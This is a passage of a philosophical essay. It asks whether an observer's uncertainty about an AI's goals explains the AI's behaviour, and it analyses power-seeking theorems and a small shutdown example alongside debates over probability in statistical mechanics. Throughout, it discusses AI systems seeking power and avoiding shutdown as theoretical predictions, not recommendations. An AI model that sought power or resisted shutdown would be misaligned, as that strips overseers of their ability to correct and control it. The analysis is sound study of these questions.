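# Whether an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals can explain what the AI does

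## Goals, power and an observer's credence

Many researchers expect that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to gain power and would resist shutdown. Some of them argue for this without first settling what the AI wants. They consider a wide range of goals it might have and find that a few means, such as staying in operation or holding resources, would serve most of them. To say "most", or to take an average, they have to give each goal a weight. On one reading, the weights are an observer's degrees of belief, so the average reflects the observer's uncertainty about which goal the AI has.

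An AI's actual goal is the one it acts on, whatever anyone believes about it. Two people who know different things about the same AI can assign different probabilities to its goals, and the AI does the same thing in either case. So it is not obvious that an observer's uncertainty explains anything about the AI. Whether it does depends on how the AI makes its choice and how the observer arrives at a forecast.

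### Final goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a person who wants to see a friend in another town has the instrumental goal of catching the train. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as staying in operation, serve a wide range of final goals. Later writers usually start from the wording of the philosopher Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that securing certain things makes success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, and infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The standard example is survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by being around to act, so it has a reason to survive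 even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Bostrom offers this argument as a method of prediction, so it involves an observer from the start. He also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a forecaster cannot infer an AI's goals from its abilities. A forecaster who trusts the designers' competence can predict that the AI will pursue the goal they chose. If the AI is a digital copy of a human brain, it may keep the human's motivations. A forecaster who has neither kind of information and knows virtually nothing about the AI's final goals can base predictions only on convergent means.

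Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both point out that Bostrom's sentence conflates two claims. The first is that power would help with most goals. The second is that agents with most goals will seek power. The second does not follow from the first, because seeking power can mean sacrificing other things an agent values. Gallow grants that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try for it because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The formal work has a separate quantity for each claim, and it helps to keep the two quantities apart.

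### The formal model

Thorstad notes that most theorems about power-seeking build on a model from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The model is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. It has a finite number of states, each a complete situation the AI can be in. In every state the AI takes an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. A reward function represents the AI's goal by assigning a number to each state, and the AI collects that number at every time step it spends in the state.

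A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted sum of the rewards it brings in, and an optimal policy achieves the highest value available. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, but concede that policies learned in practice are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove anything about what superintelligent AI will do.

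In the model, the reward function represents the AI's goal. In actual training, reward is a signal that developers use to shape a system, and the system can end up with a different goal. Thorstad recalls an agent that trained on opening chests with keys and developed a goal of collecting keys. Turner came to think this difference was serious. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post on the same line of results. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want, because it was badly unrealistic about what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. His objection is to applying the model to trained systems. It doesn't affect the definitions, which are enough for asking what an average over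 goals means.

### The three-goal example

A small example shows the issue. An AI in a start state can either enter Off or continue to a hub, and from the hub it can go to A or B. Once it enters Off, A or B, it stays there for good. Its goal is exactly one of these three states, and its reward function gives 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Wanting Off can represent any goal that makes shutdown better than the available alternatives.

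The AI's actions follow from its actual goal and the layout of the states. Take γ = 0.9 and an AI whose goal is A. If it continues to the hub and then enters A, it arrives after two steps and collects 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. It would collect nothing by entering Off, so it continues. An AI whose goal is B also continues to the hub, but then enters B. An AI whose goal is Off collects 9 by entering Off at once and nothing by continuing, so it enters Off.

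An outsider knows the layout and, about the goal, only that it is one of the three. The outsider gives each goal a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 1/3. A goal distribution, written D in the formulas, assigns probabilities to the goals an AI might have. Here D consists of the outsider's credences.

The outsider may want to know what the AI will do first. The relevant quantity is an action's optimality probability, which is the probability, under a goal distribution, that the action is best for the AI's goal.

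`P_D(s, a) = probability, for R drawn from D, that some optimal policy for R takes action a in state s`

In the full definition, this also depends on γ, which does not affect the example. The word "some" means that if two actions are tied for best under a goal, both count as best for it, so the probabilities of rival actions can add up to more than 1. There are no ties at the start state. Continuing is best if the goal is A or B, and entering Off is best if the goal is Off. The outsider therefore gives continuing an optimality probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and entering Off the remaining 1/3.

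Or the outsider may ask how good a position each state is. Expected power measures how well an AI could do from a state, averaged over a goal distribution. Turner and colleagues write it POWER and define it, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, as

`POWER_D(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)], with R drawn from D`

Here R is one candidate reward function, and the starred V is the value of the best policy for R, starting from state s. The E is the average over the candidates, weighted by their probability under D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the AI gets for already being in s, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1, where the sums would otherwise grow without limit.

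At the hub, with γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If the goal is A, the AI reaches A one step later and collects a total reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The reward at the hub is 0, so nothing is subtracted, and 9 times 1/9 is 1. The same holds for B. If the goal is Off, the AI can no longer reach it from the hub and gets 0. The average over the three goals is 2/3.

In Off, an AI that wants Off collects 10 in all, including 1 for already being there. Subtracting that 1 leaves 9, which the factor scales to 1. An AI that wants A or B gets 0, so the average over the three goals is 1/3. Setting γ to 0.9 made the sums easier but does not affect the result, since γ cancels in both cases.

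| The AI's goal | Outsider's credence | Best first move | Scaled value at the hub | Scaled value in Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/3 | enter Off | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1/3 | continue | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | continue | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the goals | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The start state has more expected power than either of these, about 0.93 with γ = 0.9, because all three end states are still within reach and the only loss is the extra step on the way to A or B. Continuing to the hub therefore lowers the AI's expected power. It still counts as power-seeking because Turner and colleagues define the term by comparison. An action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with at least as much expected power as the other's, and continuing to the hub rules out fewer end states than Off does.

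The outsider's probability that an action is best can differ from the expected power of the state it leads to. Both are 2/3 in the example because each goal is all or nothing and all three give the same reward. Suppose the reward function for the goal Off gave 3 in Off instead of 1. No AI would behave differently, and continuing would still be best with probability 2/3, but the expected power of Off would rise to 1, which is more than the hub's. Turner and colleagues give another case, in which rewards vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with expected power 3/4 and the other to a state with expected power 2/3, yet the first action is best with a probability of only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

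This formalizes the distinction in Gallow's billion-dollar example. Expected power corresponds to the claim that a position would be useful to have, and it depends on how much is at stake under each goal. Optimality probability corresponds to the claim about what agents will do. An observer who wants to forecast an optimal AI's next move should use optimality probability. High expected power in the position an action leads to is at best a hint that the AI will take that action.

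### Whose probabilities they are

The mathematics doesn't determine what a goal distribution represents. It could be how often some training process produces each goal, or just a range of goals against which to measure an AI's abilities. The literature does give good support for reading it as an observer's credences, though the idea takes a slightly different form in each of the main papers.

Turner and colleagues introduce distributions over reward functions by observing that people may be unsure which one an agent will optimize. Someone may be about to deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, or may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. Turner and colleagues let the distribution represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function" and ask what behaviour to expect from optimal policies. They remark that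 what optimal policies tend to do "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs". In their own small environment, an observer gives going left a probability of 1 if certain that the reward lies in a particular state on the left, and 0 if certain that it lies in the matching state on the right.

In the same passage they add that their power-seeking results "do not hinge on such uncertainty". The results also cover degenerate distributions, which put all the probability on a single reward function. A fully informed observer has such a distribution, with credence 1 in the AI's actual goal, and so does an observer who is certain but wrong. The theorems don't require uncertainty because they compare a goal distribution with its permutations, which are versions of it that swap which states receive which rewards.

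The figures in the three-goal example do depend on the observer's credences. An observer with credence 1 in A puts the optimality probability of continuing at 1, the hub's expected power at 1 and Off's expected power at 0. For an observer with credence 1 in Off, these values are 0, 0 and 1. So the disclaimer is correct about the theorems, but anyone who quotes a particular probability or level of expected power still needs to explain where the weights came from.

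Turner and colleagues say less about belief when they define power. They adopt a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and here the distribution specifies that range. They return to belief in their closing discussion, where they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They immediately add that people do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A developer's credences will therefore differ from the outsider's.

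Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more explicit about the role of ignorance. He asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would probably choose. The utility function assigns a number to each final outcome, rather than to each state as in Turner and colleagues' work. The randomness represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's final goals, and Tarsney makes only the assumptions he thinks this ignorance justifies. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, so that no outcome gets special treatment. No region of possible utility functions may have probability zero. And the agent must, with probability 1, care about something, meaning that it doesn't rate every outcome alike.

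The outsider in the three-goal example passes the first of these tests because Off, A and B each get 1/3, and the last because each goal favours one end state over the others. The outsider fails the middle test, having ruled out every AI that values A fairly highly and B even more. An outsider who knows that there are exactly three possible goals already knows a good deal. Assuming this knowledge makes the example less realistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

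Tarsney also chooses his definition of power with the observer's position in mind. In ordinary speech, a powerful agent may be one that can get what it wants, but a forecaster who does not know what the agent wants cannot measure power that way. Tarsney therefore looks for a measure that does not depend on the agent's particular goals. He says that he has given no argument for regarding the goals of real future AI systems as random or nearly random.

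Gallow states the credence reading most directly. He puts a probability distribution over all the desires that Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, could have, and tells readers to think of it as "our probability distribution over Sia's desires". He then asks which acts we should expect of her in a given decision if she is ideally rational. When she has n acts to choose from, an act is convergent in his weak sense if an observer who knows almost nothing about her desires should give it a probability above 1/n. Continuing to the hub is convergent for the outsider in this sense, because its probability is 2/3 and the threshold is 1/2. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Gallow describes Sia's desires as randomly sampled, which sounds like a claim about where they come from. The same distribution can represent both descriptions, but they are not equivalent, because a person can be completely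 ignorant of a goal that somebody chose carefully.

Thorstad restates the framework with c, for credences, in place of D. Expected power becomes power relative to c, and optimality probability becomes the credence that an act is among the optimal ones. It is less clear whose credences these are. He introduces them as credences that agents have over possible reward functions, and he says the comparison of two states holds whatever "the agent's credences about reward" may be. Yet he motivates the same comparison by speaking of "any credences we might have about reward". The slip doesn't affect the theorems, which hold for any credences, but who is uncertain matters a great deal for the question of explanation. An AI's uncertainty about its own goal is part of the process that produces its choices, whereas an outsider's uncertainty is not. In the three-goal example, the AI has no doubt about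 its goal.

Thorstad later writes that an agent with known values "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". (An involution is a permutation that swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest where they are.) Nor does she maximize averages of such permuted values. Suppose that the AI in the example wants A. It compares 8.1 with 0 and continues to the hub, without using the outsider's 2/3. If the outsider picked up some evidence and moved to 1/10 or 9/10, the AI would still continue. If its actual goal were Off, it would enter Off, and an outsider with no new evidence would still put the probability of continuing at 2/3. The AI continues because it wants A and can only get there through the hub.

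## Whether ignorance about a system can explain what it does

### The objection and its premises

Since the AI chooses without using the outsider's 2/3, one might argue that the outsider's uncertainty explains nothing about what the AI does. The argument's first premise is that a factor explains an action only if changing that factor, and nothing else, would have changed the action. The second is that changing an observer's credence, while holding the AI and its environment fixed, leaves the action unchanged. Together, these premises imply that the observer's credence does not explain the action.

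The three-goal example supports the premise about changing credences, since an AI that wants A continues whatever the outsider believes. The AI's goal and the layout do affect what it does. If a door led straight from the start state to A, the AI would skip the hub, because it would collect 9 through the door and only 8.1 through the hub. Even some numbers in the AI's own calculation fail the test. Changing γ, for example, doesn't change the first move, because at any γ between 0 and 1 continuing gives the AI some reward and entering Off gives it none.

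The words "holding the AI and its environment fixed" matter because an observer's credence can change along with the AI's action without causing it, or can affect the action by changing the environment. A fully informed observer has credence 1 in A when the AI wants A, and would have had credence 1 in Off if it had wanted Off. This observer's credence changes along with the action, as a barometer reading changes with the weather. But if someone fools the observer with a forged document and leaves the AI alone, the credence changes and the action doesn't. A worried developer might also block the way to the hub, in which case the developer's belief affects what the AI does, but only by changing the environment. The premise can fail for an AI that is itself uncertain about something or that responds to what people believe, but neither is true of the AI in the example.

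The premise that explanations must make a difference is easier to doubt. The usual counterexamples involve backups. Suppose a supervising program would move the AI to the hub whenever it failed to go there by itself. If an AI that wants A goes there by itself, its goal surely explains why it is at the hub, even though it would have ended up there whatever it wanted. So the premise is too strong. A weaker version requires only that the factor make a difference in some circumstances, for example with the supervising program switched off. The goal meets this requirement, but the credence still doesn't, because in the example no arrangement of states and programs lets a change in the credence alone alter the AI's move.

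Some good explanations may also cite facts that could not have been otherwise, or show how little some factor mattered. The fact that two of the three goals call for the same first move could be of this kind, and it is reasonable to ask whether it helps explain one AI's action. But it is a fact about the goals and the layout, not about anyone's credence.

### Milk in coffee

Philosophers of physics have long had a version of this dispute about statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat, gases and liquids from the motion of particles. They were not writing about AI, so the parallels with the three-goal example are this report's own.

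Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, uses the example of milk just poured into coffee. A microstate is the exact position and momentum of every particle in the cup. A macrostate is a coarser description that fits a vast number of microstates, such as "freshly poured milk in hot coffee". The laws of motion determine what each microstate turns into. By the standard way of measuring sets of microstates, the overwhelming majority of those that fit this description turn into evenly mixed coffee within a minute or two. Physicists conclude that mixing was overwhelmingly likely, and this is the textbook explanation of why milk mixes.

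The unknown microstate corresponds to the AI's actual goal. The laws of motion correspond to the layout and the assumption that the AI chooses optimally, since these determine the outcome once the hidden fact is given. On what Meacham calls the indifference approach, the probabilities are the credences that a rational person should have if they know only the macrostate and the laws. The outsider's 1/3 for each goal is the same kind of credence. On the main rival approach Meacham discusses, the probabilities are part of the simplest informative description of the world, a compact way of recording how often things happen.

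In *Time and Chance* (2000), Albert finds "something completely insane" in using indifference to explain why milk mixes into coffee. Even if there were a single natural way to spread probability over the microstates, he asks, how could our ignorance of them help make the milk dissolve? He argues that if probabilities have something to do with how things turn out in the world, knowing next to nothing about a cup of coffee can't tell anyone what those probabilities are, and that if they have nothing to do with it, they can't explain how the coffee behaves.

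A 2006 letter in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014) passes on a version of the complaint that is even closer to the difference-making argument. In this version, if our ignorance of an ice cube's microstate were part of the reason it melts, the ice might have behaved differently for beings who could see the microstate. The letter adds that, with credences of this kind, we would expect melting whatever sort of world we lived in. The outsider has the same problem if the 1/3 for each goal comes only from lack of information, because the outsider would assign the same numbers in a world where every AI ever built wanted Off.

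It takes care to keep ignorance out of the explanation. In his review of *Time and Chance*, Huggett agrees with Albert that ignorance cannot explain why ice melts, but he points out that Albert at one point words his own postulate so that it treats all the microstates compatible with the information we happen to have as equally likely. Huggett objects that our happening to know certain facts cannot explain the melting either, though he presumes the wording is a slip.

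### What the defenders reply

If the probabilities are read as credences, the particles' initial state and the laws of motion still make the coffee mix. The probabilities concern what to believe about the mixing without knowing the initial state. Frigg (2010), in *Probability in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, regards the idea that ignorance causes the mixing as a misreading of the theory. He also raises two fundamental objections to a proposal for the main alternative, which treats the probabilities as objective chances. He concludes that only an epistemic reading, on which the probabilities concern what people know or believe, can overcome these objections.

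Uffink also defends epistemic probabilities, and Meacham groups him with Frigg as denying that statistical mechanics explains why ice melts or milk mixes. On this view, only the initial conditions and the laws explain these events, and the probabilities can explain only why a person should expect them. A defender of this view accepts the conclusion of the difference-making argument and replies that the credence was never meant to explain the event.

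Meacham thinks that this position is radical and would require giving up a lot. He recalls that when he first heard the statistical story, he seemed to understand better why gases spread out, although he already knew that they consist of particles obeying laws. If the reply is right, he had learned nothing of explanatory value. He also cites the philosopher Strevens's point that scientists in the late nineteenth century accepted statistical mechanics even though it made no new predictions, which is puzzling if it also explained nothing. Photosynthesis depends on processes that are only very probable according to statistical mechanics, so the textbook explanation of photosynthesis would also have to be rejected, along with much of biology and chemistry.

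Meacham shows that a defender can't avoid this problem by pointing to the empirical facts that go into the probabilities. Suppose we ask why the milk mixed, given the laws and the macrostate of freshly poured milk. The answer is that mixing was overwhelmingly probable given those facts. If that probability is a credence, the answer amounts to a rule about what to believe, which doesn't explain what the milk did. The same is true of the three-goal example. Suppose we ask why the AI continued, given the layout and that it wants one of the three states. Replying that someone who knows only that much should give continuing a probability of 2/3 doesn't explain why the AI continued.

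Rejecting explanations based on an observer's uncertainty has less serious consequences for AI than for physics, though. Statistical mechanics has a vast record of successful use, and the rest of science relies on its explanations. Averages over the goals of advanced AI have no comparable record, so someone who says that only an AI's goal, its environment and its way of choosing explain its actions does not have to give up any established science.

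One can also claim less for the probabilities without denying that they explain anything. Leeds, whom Meacham cites among those who would restrict the scope of statistical mechanics, thinks Albert claims more for the probabilities than the theory needs. Someone equally cautious about a probability distribution over an AI's goals would use it to make particular forecasts in a known environment, and would not present it as a general law about what AIs want.

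### Explanation relative to what someone knows

The difference-making argument depends on a distinction between explaining an event and giving someone a reason to expect it. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s dominated the study of scientific explanation, thought the two were nearly the same. On his account, a statistical explanation is an argument that makes the event highly probable. If he is right, an observer's credences might explain what an AI does.

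Hempel's best-known example is a patient who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Most such patients recover, so the infection and the treatment together make recovery highly probable. But some strains resist penicillin. If the patient has a resistant strain, adding this fact makes recovery highly improbable, even though every premise of the original argument is still true. Hempel therefore required an explanation to take account of all the relevant information in the accepted body of knowledge. He accepted that this makes a statistical explanation always relative to a state of knowledge.

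The outsider's 2/3 is too low to count as highly probable. But suppose there were a hundred possible goals, each with a credence of 1/100, and the AI had to pass through the hub for all of them except Off. The outsider would then give continuing a probability of 0.99. If the AI did continue, the outsider could explain this in Hempel's sense, relative to what the outsider knew. Another observer, who had accepted a mistaken report that the AI wanted Off, could not explain the same move.

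Alberto Coffa objected in the 1970s that Hempel's account of statistical explanation leaves no explanation of the event itself. A deductive explanation from laws and initial conditions can be correct even if nobody knows it, and people can be wrong in thinking they have found it. Hempel's statistical explanations exist only relative to what someone knows, so there is no explanation independent of that knowledge for the person to be right or wrong about.

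Coffa's objection is convincing in the AI's case. The two observers disagree about whether they can explain the move, but nothing about the AI corresponds to their disagreement. An obvious candidate for the explanation they both lack is that the AI wanted a state it could reach only through the hub. That was true before either observer considered the move, and it involves no probabilities. The objection has more troubling consequences for truly random events, where no further fact would have settled the outcome, but in the three-goal example the goal and the layout settle it.

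### Three questions about one move

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why this AI continued to the hub, why an observer should have expected it to, and why AIs with different goals make the same move. An observer's credence about the AI's goals is relevant to each question in a different way.

The explanation just given of why this AI continued doesn't include anyone's credences. Ismael makes this point in *Do statistical mechanical probabilities need quantum shuffling?* with the example of a village where 9 out of 10 children die before the age of two. The death rate doesn't adequately explain why a particular child died. It may help a doctor who hasn't yet examined the child decide which causes to look for, but it adds nothing once the doctor knows the child's physical state. Likewise, once an investigator has established that the AI wants A, learning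 that the outsider gave A a probability of 1/3 doesn't help explain what the AI did.

An observer's credence has even less to do with the event than the village rate, which is at least a fact about the village. *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation* (Emery 2012) illustrates this with a story. Sally, a physicist, is at home and remarks that the next silver atom in her experiment will very likely swing upwards. She doesn't know that an intruder has tampered with the apparatus. If her remark was about the chance of the atom's going up, the intruder may have made it false. If she was reporting her credence, the report is still true, because her degree of belief hasn't changed. Similarly, if somebody retrained the AI overnight to want Off, an outsider who didn't know could truthfully report the same credence in the morning.

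The AI's action does change the outsider's credences, as one would expect of beliefs that follow evidence. When the outsider sees the AI continue, they rule out the goal Off, and their credences in A and B rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each.

Credences can help explain why an observer should have expected the move. The outsider's 2/3 is consistent with the outsider's credences in the three goals. Ismael names three things a probability distribution can do without helping to produce the event. It can guide expectation, indicate how much of an outcome is due to the laws and how much to where things happened to start, and help show how well the evidence supports a theory.

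Still, ignorance may not even explain why anyone should expect a particular outcome. One reason is that equal probabilities may not express ignorance at all. Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, imagines going to a dinner without knowing what the hosts will cook. A guest who gives every dish in the cookbook the same credence seems ignorant. But a guest who gives "sea bass on quinoa pilaf" a credence of 1/2, and "anything else" the other 1/2, appears to have rather specific information about the menu. The outsider's ignorance likewise gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the AI's goals over another. With equal credences, the probability that the AI continues is 2/3 if the goals are divided into Off, A and B, but 1/2 if they are divided into "wants Off" and "wants something else".

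The trouble gets worse with a continuous range of possibilities, such as Albert's example of the numbers between 0 and 1. One legitimate measure makes the upper half of the range as large as the lower half, while another, which measures the stretch from a to b as b² − a², makes it three times as large. He reports that nobody has found an argument that either measure is more natural. An observer who knows only that some feature of the AI's goal lies between 0 and 1 could therefore make quite different forecasts from the same ignorance, depending on which measure they used.

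The other ground for doubt is that deriving 2/3 from the outsider's credences does not show that the outsider ought to have those credences. The same kind of arithmetic would support a forecast of 1/10 for someone who started with a credence of 9/10 in Off. This objection seems right, but it only limits what credences can explain. They still explain why a person who holds them should expect the AI to continue, though explaining why anyone else should expect this requires evidence about the AI's goals.

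People are right to treat the microstates of milk and coffee as equally likely because long experience shows that this works. Huggett points out that anyone who used a probability distribution on which milk was likely to separate from coffee would soon learn to drop it. Ismael argues more generally that physicists who assign probabilities to things they don't know are relying on claims about how typical systems behave, and that they can test those claims by collecting statistics.

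Without such experience, equal weights can give badly wrong answers. Albert imagines all the apartments on earth that contain a spatula. If every position for the spatula were equally likely, the ratio of spatulas in bathtubs to spatulas in kitchen drawers would match the ratio of bathtub space to drawer space. Hardly any are in bathtubs, because people put spatulas in drawers. Albert uses the example to argue against applying equal weights to arbitrary descriptions of a physical system, and he then restricts his postulate to macrostates. Goals that developers have tried to put into an AI seem more like spatulas than molecules, because which goals the AI ends up with depends on what the developers were aiming for and how well they managed it.

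Huggett describes a similar problem in physics, using a device from Albert's book that prepares a system so that its entropy will start to fall an hour later. An observer who arrives after 59 minutes, sees nothing unusual and treats all the microstates compatible with what they see as equally likely will conclude that such a fall is extremely improbable in the next few minutes. The observer reasons correctly from what is visible, but the prediction will soon be wrong. An outsider who meets an AI deliberately trained to want Off is in much the same position.

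AIs that want A and AIs that want B both continue, despite their different goals, because the hub lies on the only route to either state. Nobody's credences are part of this explanation, and they don't explain how many AIs continue either. If 200 out of 300 AIs continue, that is because 200 of them want A or B, given the layout. A further explanation might describe the training process that gave them those goals, and it could include probabilities. Emery proposes that chances differ from other probabilities in that they explain the frequencies associated with them. A goal distribution that described how often training produces each goal might qualify as chances, but an observer's goal distribution doesn't qualify just by containing the same numbers.

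### Forecast or statement of ignorance

Even if observers' credences can't explain why an AI acts as it does, "AIs tend to seek power" means more than that nobody knows what AIs want. Bacciagaluppi (2020), in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*, recommends distinguishing what a probability is from what it is about. The outsider's 2/3 is the outsider's degree of belief, but it is about the AI's next move, and what the AI does can show that the forecast was poor.

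The forecast depends on the AI's environment as well as on the outsider's ignorance. Suppose the outsider still gives each goal a credence of 1/3 but learns that the route from the hub to B has been permanently closed. An AI that wants B now gets nothing whichever first move it makes, so both moves count as optimal for it. The optimality probability of continuing stays at 2/3, because continuing is still optimal for goals A and B. The optimality probability of entering Off doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, because entering Off is now optimal for goal B as well as goal Off. The hub's expected power falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the same as Off's. The outsider knows no more about the AI's goal than before, but no longer has any reason to expect the AI to prefer the hub to Off.

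So on the credence reading, the claim that AIs tend to seek power is a forecast. It depends on credences about the AI's goals, facts about the environment, and the assumption that the AI chooses well. If the outsider is wrong about the environment, or the AI chooses badly, the forecast can fail even if the outsider has described their own ignorance perfectly.

The word "tend" is misleading, however, because it suggests that each AI is biased towards power, as a loaded die is biased towards six. In the three-goal example, each AI's goal determines its move, so none of them has a two-thirds tendency to do anything. If an AI instead chose at random, continuing two times out of three, 2/3 would describe how it works. Albert explores a similar possibility for coffee. In one version of quantum mechanics, particles undergo spontaneous random jolts, and he suggests that these could be the source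 of the probabilities in statistical mechanics. The probabilities would then be part of the process itself and would not depend on what anyone knows.

Some probabilities may fall between these cases. Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, argues that treating the probabilities of statistical mechanics as purely a matter of belief or purely a matter of physics is problematic. He proposes a mixed kind, which he calls epistemic chances. *Review of Myrvold Beyond Chance and Credence* describes them as a halfway house between chance and credence. On his account, reasonable people may start with different credences about a system's initial state, but the system's dynamics may lead nearly all of those credences to the same probability for the outcome. That probability then depends much more on the physics than on anyone's opinions.

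The 2/3 in the three-goal example, by contrast, depends on the observer. With the original layout, the optimality probability of continuing is 1 minus the observer's credence in Off. An observer whose credence in Off is 0.9 gets 0.1, and one whose credence is 0.01 gets 0.99. The layout makes the forecast depend on this one credence, but it doesn't bring the two observers' forecasts any closer together.

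## What holds whatever the observer believes

### Counting arrangements

Two observers who disagree about an AI's goal may still agree about the positions the AI could occupy. Turner and colleagues look for a sense in which the hub gives an AI more power than Off, whichever observer's credences are used. Their definition of expected power isn't enough by itself because, as they point out, a distribution that puts all its weight on a shutdown state gives that state the maximum expected power. So they take any goal distribution and consider every version of it made by moving its rewards to different states.

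Suppose an observer has credence 0.8 in Off, 0.1 in A and 0.1 in B. These numbers can be assigned to the three end states in three ways, depending on which state gets the 0.8. In each, the hub's expected power is the credence in A plus the credence in B, and Off's expected power is the credence in Off.

| Where the 0.8 goes | Expected power of the hub | Expected power of Off |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.2 | 0.8 |
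| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Two of the three arrangements favour the hub. The optimality probabilities follow the same split, so continuing is twice as likely to be optimal as entering Off.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements. A state s has at least as much expected power as a state s′ "for most distributions" if the following holds for every starting distribution D:

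`number of arrangements of D with POWER(s) > POWER(s′)  ≥  number of arrangements of D with POWER(s) < POWER(s′)`

Because D can be anything, the definition covers an observer who is certain that the AI wants Off. Moving a credence of 1 around the three end states again gives two arrangements that favor the hub and one that favors Off. The full definition also lets rewards move to the start state and the hub, which makes 30 arrangements of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of three. Of these, 18 favor the hub, 8 favor Off and 4 are ties. Ties don't count for either side.

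The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards that gives Off more expected power than the hub with one that gives the hub more. From Off, the AI can only stay in Off, while from the hub it can end up in A or in B. Swapping the labels of Off and A turns Off's only option into one of the hub's, and the hub still has B as well. If Off has more expected power in some arrangement, swapping the rewards of Off and A puts the hub ahead, because the hub now leads to the rewards that Off had, and Off has the rewards that A had, which were worth less. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so each arrangement that favors Off has its own match that favors the hub, and Off can't be ahead in more arrangements than the hub. In the table, the swap matches the first row with the second, and the third row is an additional arrangement that favors the hub.

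The theorem that holds at every discount rate needs the copy to match step by step. The hub narrowly fails this condition because A is one step away from it, whereas an AI in Off is already in its end state. The example does meet the conditions of a second theorem, for γ = 1, where only long-run average reward matters and so only the end states the AI can reach. The extra step doesn't affect expected power in the example, because γ cancels, but it can change the AI's move. Take an AI with γ = 0.9 that gets 1 per step in its favourite end state and 0.95 in each of the other two. Going through the hub reduces what it would otherwise collect by a tenth, so it should enter Off at once in all three arrangements, including the two where its favourite is A or B and the hub has more expected power.

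Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have the exact symmetry the step-by-step theorem requires. The γ = 1 version covers many more, and they apply it to the video game Pac-Man. In their example, going left runs the player into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to go left, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's score.

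Anyone who counts correctly gets the same result, so the count is a fact about the environment and doesn't show which arrangement fits the AI. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting gives every arrangement the same weight, and that some may be more likely in practice. An observer who has good evidence for putting 0.8 on Off learns nothing about the AI from hearing that two rearrangements of those credences would favour the hub. Thorstad bases his charge of "motivational inertness" on this point.

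The gap closes for an observer who treats the end states alike. If each has credence 1/3, rearranging the credences changes nothing, so there is only one arrangement, and it favors the hub. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, a result that holds for most arrangements also holds for that distribution itself.

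### Options that contain other options

Tarsney also works with even-handed observers, but for some pairs of options his results hold without that assumption. His agents make choices in a decision tree that may include chance events and has at least three possible final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. An agent picks the branch containing the lottery with the highest expected utility, breaking ties at random. For Tarsney, one position gives more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, and his first four propositions correspond to four definitions of "wider".

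He grades the results by strength. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Proposition 1 concerns inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another offers and more. The original hub doesn't include Off, because an AI that goes to the hub can no longer get to Off, but adding a door from the hub to Off would change that. An agent's favorite lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set is never worse for the agent. To show that the larger set is sometimes better, Tarsney takes a lottery that only the larger set contains. Agents can mix their strategies at random, so the lotteries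 in the smaller set form a shape without dents, and a flat surface can separate that shape from the extra lottery. This surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions also rank it highest, and there is a positive probability that one of Tarsney's random agents has such a function. Inclusion is therefore strictly convergent, since the larger set is never worse and has a positive probability of being better.

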